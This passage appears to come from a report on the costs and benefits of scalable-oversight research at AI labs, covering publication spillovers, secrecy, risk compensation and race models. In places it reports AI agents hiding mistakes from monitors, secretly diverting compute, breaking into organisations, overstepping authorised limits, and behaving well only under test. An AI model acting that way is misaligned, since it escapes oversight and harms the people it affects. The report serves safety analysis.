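where *g* is here the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. They assume that efficiency triples every year, which makes *g* about 1.1. In a simple version of the model, where doubling research effort doubles the speed of discovery and earlier ideas have no direct effect, a lead halves in under eight months without help from AI. With help at 9 percent a point, it takes about a year and a half. At the threshold it never shrinks. Automation could therefore make each capabilities researcher's effect last longer, for better or worse, even while agents take over parts of her job.

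How much an extra researcher can still contribute depends on what AI agents cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose a project needs ten hours of human judgement and 90 hours of coding. Once agents do the coding, she can direct ten projects in the time that one used to take, so she becomes more valuable. If agents then learn to choose experiments as well as she does, that advantage disappears. Ten projects also need ten times as many experiments, so a shortage of chips may stop her long before she reaches ten. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so she also has to compete with agents for chips.

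The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways to value safety research that people do now. If human and AI research simply add up, and AI systems will later do 1,000 units, a person who does one unit today adds almost nothing to the total. But people may also have to direct and judge the AI systems' work. If her research lets them safely use 10 percent more of that work, she adds 100 units.

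A commenter on the post argued that this favours scalable oversight over becoming an expert in a particular safety problem. The commenter thought that a lack of human expertise would not hold back AI research for long, but that a lack of good oversight would stop labs from using their strongest models for it, whatever the problem. The commenter described the aim as using stronger models while keeping the chance of catastrophe the same. The post's author objected that nobody can measure that chance. Someone replied that it would be enough if the safety team were equally worried by both plans. That is a weak standard when the danger is a mistake the team has missed, and a team with a bad judge may be less worried than it should be.

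On the second view, the work is most valuable if people do it before labs hand over much of their research to AI, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the handover has begun. By the company's own account, reported in Mint, it monitors about 30,000 agents at a time. Software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. An extra reviewer who read another 50 would raise the share of flagged transcripts that people see from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. A researcher who found a better way to choose the 50 might do far more good, but most of that benefit would be lost if she found it a year after the agents had started to hide their mistakes.

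## Who gains when results spread to other developers?

If a researcher at Anthropic finds a better way to choose which 50 agent transcripts a person reads, Anthropic's agents become safer to use. Other companies' agents stay as dangerous as before unless those companies learn of the method and adopt it. A catastrophe could begin at any of these companies, so the social return on her work depends partly on how far it spreads. But if her method also helps to train stronger models, every developer that learns of it can build them faster.

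### When does publishing pay?

Suppose her lab accounts for a quarter of the total risk of catastrophe, and her method cuts the risk from any developer that uses it by a tenth. If the lab keeps the method private, total risk falls by a tenth of a quarter, or 2.5 percent. If the lab publishes it and developers who account for half of the other three quarters adopt it, the method applies to 62.5 percent of the risk, and total risk falls by 6.25 percent. If the total risk is 5 percent, private use removes about 0.13 percentage points and publication removes another 0.19.

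The spillover doesn't depend on adoption in the same way, because a rival can use a better judge to raise its coding scores and never ask it to look for sabotage. Publishing therefore does more good than harm if

R·c·u > X·d

Here R is the total risk, c is the cut in risk for each developer who uses the method, and u is the share of total risk carried by the other developers who adopt it. Publishing brings powerful AI forward by d extra days, and X is Christiano's exchange rate, the amount of risk that is as bad as one day of acceleration.

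If powerful AI arriving a day earlier costs society $27 billion, as in the worked example's pessimistic case, X is about 0.0008 percentage points. Publishing this method is then worthwhile unless it brings powerful AI forward by more than about 230 days. In the smoothed version of Soares's toy model, X is about 0.014 percentage points, which lowers the limit to about 14 days. If earlier arrival benefits society, X is negative and publishing is worthwhile even if nobody adopts the method.

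Publishing is harder to justify for a weaker method. Suppose the method cuts each user's risk by only 1 percent, and publishing it loses three days. At Soares's rate, publishing does more harm than good even if every other developer adopts the method. At the lower rate, publishing is worthwhile once developers who account for about 5 percent of the total risk have adopted it.

The number of days also depends on who publishes. A trailing lab's result may advance the frontier only if the leader learns of it, while a leader that shares its results with slower rivals may not advance the frontier any further. The leader therefore seems to have the better case for publishing, although this lets its rivals catch up a little and leaves it less time for precautions.

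### What labs publish

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that collects accounts from current and former lab staff, calls for a study of how often labs publish their safety work. For now, those accounts are the main evidence, and they differ. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, though he was mainly describing work on practical risks such as hate speech and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says it publishes most of its research on existential risk, but he adds that his own freedom may not be typical. Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance on several projects.

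The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind embargoes "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Anthropic researchers told the post's author that they are generally free to publish but weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The author thinks ordinary reasons like this probably explain most unpublished safety work.

Anthropic researchers Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem across the industry in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They write that companies publish a significant fraction of their work on testing alignment late or not at all. Holding back a lab's paper may also harm the field more than holding back a typical academic one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025, found that corporate papers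 attracted far more citations each than academic ones. Judged by total citations, companies dominated research on safety and reliability even more. Although citations show that people noticed a method, they don't show that any lab used it.

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to share more in the pilot exercise of June and early July 2025, when they ran their internal tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called it a first-of-its-kind collaboration. Anthropic had an agent built on Claude hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. Claude then scored and summarised them, and staff reviewed some by hand. This is a form of AI-assisted oversight, because Claude did reading that would have taken people far too long.

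Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than it expected, and that OpenAI's o3 was about as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better. Bowman and colleagues say Anthropic also learned about Claude's limitations from OpenAI's tests. The companies exchanged findings about finished models rather than training methods, so each could learn about safety with little risk of capability spillovers.

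Labs release some tools and methods too. Anthropic has published SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for covert sabotage by AI agents, along with materials for testing whether agents turn against their employers. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. A rival could copy this method from a one-paragraph description.

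There is much less evidence that labs adopt one another's oversight methods. RLHF spread widely, but by then it had helped to sell ChatGPT. Amazon comes close to acknowledging that it uses other researchers' work. Its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says the company publishes findings at safety conferences while "borrowing learnings" that academic institutions present there, but the passage names no method.

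Published claims can also be hard to reuse. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that constitutional AI makes a model refuse 99 percent of attempts to get round its safeguards. Another lab would need the set of attempts and the scoring rules to check this, but in the example the attempts are under embargo and the scoring rules are missing. The lab would have to rebuild both before it could judge whether the method was worth adopting.

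### Why keep a better judge secret?

Scalable oversight may be the kind of safety research that labs have the most reason to hide. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* believes it makes up a large share of the labs' safety work and is "quite useful for capabilities", so labs probably don't want to publish it by default. The post gives the example of a method that reliably reduces reward hacking. Customers would pay for the resulting model, and publishing the method would give rivals the same advantage.

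A lab may also hide a method that works but costs too much, because outsiders who knew of it could ask why the lab doesn't use it.

These motives don't apply equally to every danger. Another commenter points out that customers have little reason to reward a supplier for lowering the risk of human extinction. A bank that switches to a slightly safer lab bears almost the same risk as before, because a catastrophe caused by any lab would harm it. A method that catches only rare, disastrous sabotage would therefore attract few customers, so its inventor loses little by publishing it. A lab might even gain by sharing it, because one company's disaster could put customers off every company's agents.

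If that is right, labs will mostly hide the methods that also catch everyday mistakes, and these methods tend to have the largest spillovers. Secrecy would then do less damage than it first seems, since some of them fail the test for publishing anyway. But the post's author replies that everyday and catastrophic failures are hard to separate. An agent that secretly diverts computing power to its own purposes wastes a customer's money, and its behavior is also a sign of something much worse. If a lab hides the fix for commercial reasons, its rivals remain exposed to both the waste and the greater danger.

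Secrecy may also have some benefits. A rival that cannot copy a method may have to build its own safety team, which would understand the method better and leave fewer people for capabilities work. But the rival can also go without the method, and if it does build the team, society pays for the same research twice.

### Sharing the tests and keeping the recipe

Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem with crash data. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which interviewees treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and feared that sharing data would reveal how their systems worked. The researchers propose dividing knowledge into tiers, so that companies share what is essential to safety and keep their design insights private.

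A lab with a code critic could share the kinds of bug the critic missed, the test programs, and reports of sabotage it caught, while keeping the training data and the procedure that made the critic good. Other labs could then test their own critics against the same bugs. This division works less well when the training procedure provides the protection, as it does for most of scalable oversight, because a lab that learns only what a good critic should catch still has to build one.

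Even test results can be dangerous if they reach attackers before anyone has acted on them. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A list of what a lab's critic misses could similarly help someone get malicious code past it. Labs would reduce that danger if they shared such results privately with each other and published them once they had repaired the fault.

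The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could pass results between labs. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and advances in dangerous capabilities. The public description of that agreement doesn't mention alignment or control methods. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), three of the founders now use the forum to detect rivals who train on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. This cooperation is meant to slow the spread of capabilities, not to share safety research.

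*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs share much more, including incident reports, safety techniques and computing power for safety work. Some worry that competition law forbids rivals to coordinate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two senators have nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and theft of data by Chinese companies.

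The three labs also plan a joint standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the labs hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. A standard could require every member's critic to catch a given share of planted sabotage and let each lab work out how. That would spread the protection without forcing any lab to reveal its methods, but meeting the standard would be expensive for labs with weaker safety teams.

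Results can also spread through outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, and public reports will follow. METR, which has also worked inside Anthropic, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An assessor that sees two labs' monitors can tell which faults each one misses, even if it isn't allowed to describe how either works.

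*On closed-door AI safety research* notes that if a law required labs to publish safety research, they might relabel safety projects as capabilities work or do fewer of them. The code critic would be easy to relabel.

### How fast do capabilities spread?

The delay between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, is a rough measure of how quickly results spread. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate of the average was three months.

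In cybersecurity the delay seems longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two recent open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older.

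| What is compared | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is closing. A four-month delay also doesn't mean that a particular idea takes four months to spread, because open-weight developers do their own research and some may be distilling closed models. A closed rival with plenty of chips and a few recruits from the leading lab could copy a training trick in weeks. Models that match on one set of tests can also be further apart on others. For example, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2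 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

### Why safety methods may take longer

GLM-5.2 gained much of the frontier models' ability without their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because refusing a request is different from supervising work that people cannot check. Methods for training models to refuse have been public for years, so GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, probably knew how to use them but had too little reason to.

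Someone who downloads a model gets its abilities at once, without having to understand how its developer produced them. They get its safeguards only if those are built into the model. AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users all require control over access, which a developer gives up when it releases the weights. A critic that checks an agent's work at the lab therefore doesn't protect anyone who runs the agent elsewhere. A critic used during training may have made the model itself more honest, and people who download the weights get that honesty too. But they can retrain the model, and AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse.

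Developers also have less reason to adopt a safety method than a capabilities method, because most of the benefit of a safety method goes to other people. So it may be optimistic to assume that developers who account for half of the remaining risk would adopt the method, unless it also helps them make something they can sell. This means the methods most likely to spread on their own are the ones with large spillovers.

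### A lead that others copy

Capabilities results can spread without anyone publishing them, because rivals can train on a product's answers, and employees change jobs or talk to friends. A lab may therefore keep only a small part of the value of its discovery. Suppose four equal labs could each save $100 million a month with a new training trick that stays useful for three years. Its inventor uses it alone for four months and saves $400 million. The other three then copy it, and competition forces all four to pass the later savings on to customers. The total savings are $13.2 billion, of which the inventor keeps about 3 percent.

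If reaching a capability sooner is beneficial, labs therefore have too little incentive to look for such tricks. If it is harmful, the inventor has helped all four labs do that harm in exchange for a four-month advantage. Even when copying doesn't advance the frontier, it gives others less time to prepare. AISI treats the delay before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. A trick that helps open-weight developers catch up a month sooner shortens a four-month delay by a quarter.

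A monitor that a lab uses on its own agents leaves much less trace in the product than a capabilities improvement does. If the lab doesn't disclose the method, rivals may not get it until they invent it themselves, and they may not try if the faults it catches are ones customers never notice. Secrecy therefore delays the spread of a capabilities result by months but may keep an oversight result inside one company for years.

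This affects where an oversight researcher should work. In the example at the start of this section, a method that her lab kept private removed 2.5 percent of the total risk. If she developed the same method at a non-profit that published it, and labs carrying 40 percent of the risk adopted it, it would remove 4 percent. The lab post is better if only people inside a lab can develop the method or get anyone to use it, and better still if her contract lets her publish.

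## Does better oversight make the lab more careful or bolder?

An oversight researcher inside a lab can try her methods on unreleased models, with far more computing power than a university could give her. If a method works, her colleagues can build it into the next training run. But her work may also lead managers to hold back a model, or make them feel safe enough to release one they would otherwise have withheld.

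### What a lab post offers and what it costs

In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued over whether it is ethical to work at companies that advance AI capabilities. They took randomly assigned sides, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion. Lawrence, who argued that it is unethical, allowed an exception for people whose research needs the weights of unreleased models or more compute than they could get elsewhere, provided they are free to choose their research and unusually resistant to money and peer pressure. He argued that almost nobody meets all these conditions.

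Access to internal models is now a weaker reason to join a lab, because METR and a few other outside assessors can also study some labs' models. But an outsider who finds a flaw can usually only report it, while an employee may be able to change how the lab trains the next model. That matters a lot for scalable oversight, since many of its methods are ways of training models.

The lab can also change what an oversight researcher works on. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* warns that managers can order employees to do research they never signed up for, and fire them if they refuse. Suppose there is a one in five chance each year that the lab moves an oversight researcher permanently to product work. Over five years, she can expect to spend about 3.4 years on oversight and 1.6 on improving the lab's products, so the oversight job she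 was offered is partly a capabilities job.

She may also become less willing to criticise her employer. Lawrence argued that pay and social pressure make some ideas, such as pausing AI development, unthinkable inside a lab. Ben suggested that a new employee could publish her red lines before joining, meet three trusted outsiders every quarter, and agree in advance to resign if two of them told her to. Lawrence doubted that many people would accept this, or that a lab would hire anyone who did, but he and Ben both wanted to see somebody try it.

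### Half the danger, twice the use

Suppose a lab lets its AI agents run ten kinds of sensitive system, such as power grids and hospital networks, and each carries an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. A new oversight method halves the risk from each system, which would reduce the total to 4.9%. But the lab now considers its agents safe enough for twenty kinds of system, and the total returns to 9.5%. If it expands to thirty, the total rises to 14%.

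This is risk compensation, which economists know best from a 1975 study in which Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. When the lab doubles its use of agents, society gets the benefits of twice as much use at about the same risk. In the report's formula, if the lab offsets a fraction *c* of the safety gain, the reduction in risk shrinks from *s* to (1 − *c*)·*s*, and the benefits of wider use count separately. If the lab offsets nine tenths of the favourable estimate of 0.05 percentage points, the reduction falls to 0.005 points, which is below the 0.006 needed to match capabilities work, before counting the benefits of wider use.

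The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* works out when a lab would choose to offset a safety gain. The lab takes the amount of safety work, *S*, as given and chooses *C*, which measures how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. Its expected payoff is

e^(−C/S) · (C + k)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab, and *k* is the value its leaders put on life without AI. The payoff is highest when *C* = *S* − *k*, or when *C* = 0 if *S* is smaller than *k*. The table shows the result when *k* is 1, first with no limit on *C* and then with a limit of 3, beyond which more capability doesn't help the lab.

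| Safety work S | C chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | C chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

If there is no limit to the capability the lab wants, more safety work always makes survival less likely once the lab has started to use AI. If there is a limit, more safety work makes survival more likely again after the lab reaches it. The post compares this to aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements made it safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

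The lab in the table is behaving rationally, because its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 when *S* rises from 1 to 2, even though it now accepts a 39% chance of catastrophe. Everyone else would gain too if they shared its values and its beliefs about the risk. But for people who value life without AI at 10 instead of 1, the expected payoff falls from 10 to 6.7. Risk compensation therefore does the most harm when the lab's interests differ greatly from society's.

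The post's author does not claim the effect is large for AI, and thinks compensation is probably only partial in most fields. Labs need time to respond, and the world is safer in the meantime. One commenter objected that nobody was holding AI back much for safety, so safety work had little restraint to relax. The author agreed that this was true at the time but expected it to change once AI systems offered enormous benefits at a large risk.

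One proposal for limiting risk compensation is to improve the safety of the system a lab was going to deploy anyway, while doing less for a more capable system it was holding back. Scalable oversight aims at almost the opposite, since its methods are supposed to keep working as models become more capable. This makes it unusually easy for a lab to use them to move faster. The research may still be worth doing, because the most capable systems also most need supervision.

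### What would the lab have done without the test?

Oversight research also produces information about how dangerous a model is, which can make a lab more careful. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an AI-assisted review catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes the review then has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous.

| What the lab would do without the review | What it does with the review | Chance of releasing a dangerous model |
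|---|---|---|
| Release the model | Release it only if it passes | Falls from 10% to 2% |
| Hold the model back | Release it if it passes | Rises from 0% to 2% |
| Release the model | Release it whatever the result | Stays at 10% |

The same review makes the lab in the top row more careful and the lab in the middle row bolder, although the bolder lab also gives society a useful model 90% of the time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses labs like the one in the bottom row, arguing that evaluating risk loses much of its value if competition prevents a developer from holding back.

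These figures assume that the lab knows how good the review is. If the review catches only 30% of dangerous models, the lab in the middle row releases a dangerous model 7% of the time while believing it does so 2% of the time. An oversight researcher can reduce this danger by measuring what her method misses and making sure managers know about it.

Shared information may also restrain the least cautious lab. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* pointed out that the developer most likely to press ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger. Much technical safety research helps developers agree on the size of the risk, so it could reduce risk even if labs offset most safety improvements by taking more risks.

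### How rivals respond

Competition gives a lab another reason to use a safety gain to move faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two rival states that can deploy either a weaker technology they understand well or a more powerful one that could cause a disaster for both. Suppose the weaker version carries a 1% risk of disaster and the powerful one 10%, which a state considers too high. If researchers cut the 10% to 4%, the state may switch to the powerful version, which raises its risk from 1% to 4%. If they cut it to 0.5%, the state still switches, but the risk falls from 1% to 0.5%.

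Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce risk when rivals are very hostile, because such rivals are already willing to use the most dangerous version. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a related model and similarly concludes that safety improvements help most reliably at companies that care little about safety, since these already push performance as far as they can. Modeling Cooperation warns that competition can eliminate the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice.

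Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, look at companies that divide their compute between performance and safety. A company's performance, *p*, and its odds of not causing a disaster, *s*, are

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

where *X_p* and *X_s* are the compute spent on each. *A* and *B* measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more of it. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a company doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, odds of 99 to 1 fall to about 83 to 1. With θ at 0.5, they rise to about 118 to 1. Scalable oversight can be seen as an attempt to lower θ, so that safety keeps up as models improve.

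Jensen and colleagues study subsidies for a company's compute rather than that change. They find that helping a company that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival often raises the risk, partly because the rival cuts corners to keep up. A subsidy large enough to leave the rival with no real chance of winning makes a disaster very unlikely. They checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of numbers, which they say does not amount to a proof.

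A firm's caution can also spread to its competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms to the race shifts resources towards speed. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its rivals should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

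The two results are compatible. A subsidy makes the cautious company a stronger competitor, which puts pressure on its rival, while a commitment to go slower reduces that pressure. Better oversight could have either effect. A critic that improves a lab's products gives rivals a reason to hurry, but a review whose findings the lab has publicly promised to follow may let them slow down.

Progress on safety can also make restraint cheaper. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed. When either firm's capabilities pass the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is a constant *h* per year, two firms level with the threshold do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing when

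h ≥ (1 − q) · m

Here *q* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *m* is the yearly growth in each firm's profits when both race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety progresses at half the top speed, restraint is worthwhile when the risk of disaster is at least 10% a year. If safety progresses at four fifths of the top speed, a risk of 4% a year is enough.

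Fudenberg and Koh show that even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for longer. Their model assumes safety progress comes from outside the firms, so it does not cover the case where a firm's own oversight team also makes its products more competitive.

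A lab's position in the race may also matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind in a simulated race to unsafe choices. Managers of a real lab may behave differently from participants in an experiment, but Stafford and colleagues' model also implies that a capable competitor that has fallen behind can be especially willing to take risks. A trailing lab may therefore be the most tempted to use a better oversight method to release sooner.

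### Releases and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a competitive disadvantage. It is weak evidence of risk compensation, because the new condition depends on what rivals are doing and not on how safe Anthropic's models have become. But it makes it less certain that the company would pause development after a worrying result from an oversight team.

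Anthropic still holds back at times. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In July, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A lab can evidently pause without a pledge, though Anthropic did so after something had already gone wrong.

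OpenAI's decisions offer evidence for both answers. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) identified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI probably would not have released the model so widely without such safeguards, so safety work seems to have let the lab be bolder in this case. Better oversight could have the same effect.

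Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the best recent example of a safety test apparently stopping a commercial release. It is unclear from the published accounts whether AI-assisted review helped to find the fault, so the example does not show that scalable oversight made the difference. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

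By late September OpenAI had also paused training and other work with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The earlier estimates left out the spillover this creates. If an oversight team's method lets OpenAI end such a pause a week sooner, its next models could arrive up to a week earlier. By comparison, the worked example allowed 3.7 days for 1,000 researchers in a year.

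The pauses also weaken the objection that safety work can't make labs less cautious because they show no restraint to begin with. A method that corrected GPT-6.1 Astra's fault would give OpenAI a reason to release the model. If the correction is real, society gets a useful model at a lower risk than the lab had feared. If the model has only learned to stay within its limits during tests, the researchers will have helped to release a dangerous system that the lab had held back.

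### Is it harmful to take the job?

Ellen argues that technical safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind does more harm than good. He thinks safety researchers cannot catch up while their colleagues keep making models larger and connecting them to more of the outside world. The safety researchers' methods help sell products, and their findings about dangerous capabilities can inspire others to build them. A visible safety team also helps the lab recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. If he is right about the research, the team removes almost no risk and still helps the lab grow.

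The value of a safety reputation is hard to measure but could be significant. Suppose every ten oversight researchers help the lab attract one capabilities researcher who would otherwise have worked outside AI. The 1,000 oversight researchers in the worked example would then bring in 100 such people and speed up capabilities by about 1.1 days, almost twice the lower estimate of 0.6 days from better training. If each day of speedup costs society $27 billion, the team has to cut the risk of catastrophe by another 0.0009 percentage points to compensate.

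One more researcher probably affects the lab's reputation much less than the whole team does. Politicians and customers may notice that a lab has a safety team, but few could tell whether it has 50 members or 51. One commenter replied to Ellen that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, somebody less skilled and less concerned will take it, and the lab will advertise its safety work just the same. The commenter also thought persuasive employees can change what a whole organisation believes, and so would even encourage safety-minded people to take capabilities jobs, where they would see more of what the lab was building and colleagues would find their warnings harder to dismiss.

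Ellen answered that people should not treat working at a lab as only an individual decision. If 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, stopped recommending lab jobs and explained why, a whole community would learn that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. He also complained that its job board listed commercial and engineering roles at the labs, and that many readers would apply without seeing its warnings. Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours' recommendations improve the labs' image.

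80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. The article it cited in support also urged "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm, and said the answer varies with the person and the role. The exchange dates from 2024 or earlier, so the organisation's advice may have changed.

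Ben made a narrower case for taking such a job. He thought it could be right for someone who had a concrete plan for preventing a catastrophe, or who was prepared to resign publicly when the company did something unusually bad. A senior employee might also use the position to tell outsiders how dangerous the work is. Lawrence replied that such people are very rare. He said he and Ben agreed that perhaps fewer than ten of the thousands who had joined labs citing safety concerns fit Ben's description. These were guesses, and more lab employees have spoken out since, including those who testified in New York in October 2026.

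They also disagreed about what else these people could do. Lawrence thought there was plenty of useful research outside the labs, as well as jobs in policy and independent testing that organisations struggled to fill. Ben guessed that the companies employed roughly 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, and doubted that outside organisations could hire them all. He expected most of them to take ordinary jobs at other technology companies or trading firms. If he is right, a researcher who turns down a lab job often gives up safety work altogether, which is better only if her work at the lab would have done harm.

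A commenter on the debate said both sides had overlooked that a less careful lab might take the lead if safety-minded people refused to help the most careful one. The argument is strongest for a researcher choosing between labs that differ greatly in how they treat bad news. Before she accepts an offer, she can ask whether the oversight team has ever delayed a release, who can overrule it, and whether she may tell outsiders when they do.

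## Should a lab move compute from capabilities research to safety research?

An oversight researcher who joins a lab will also want compute, which the lab has to take from capabilities research or from its customers. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how a lab divides its compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). For research done by AI agents, the safety share was 12 percent.

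Aditya Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic called both figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work when it served safety and capabilities equally. Much of scalable oversight could serve both equally, so the 6 percent may leave some of it out. The figure also covers only one week. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to monitor such measurements, and it expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down.

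Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the registration statement it filed with American regulators before selling shares to the public. At most 27 percent of that went on serving paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66 percent, or $5.93 billion, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If 6 percent of that $5.93 billion was for safety, safety research received about $360 million in six months, or 4 percent of all the compute spending.

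Anthropic tells investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. But its filing gives no figure for safety spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. At that rate, 1% of its compute costs about $400 million a year.

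### Pledges and minimum shares

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged compute would soon have been much less than 20 percent of its total, because the amount was fixed. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to You. If its stock of compute grew as fast, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 7 percent of the total a year later and less than 1 percent after three years.

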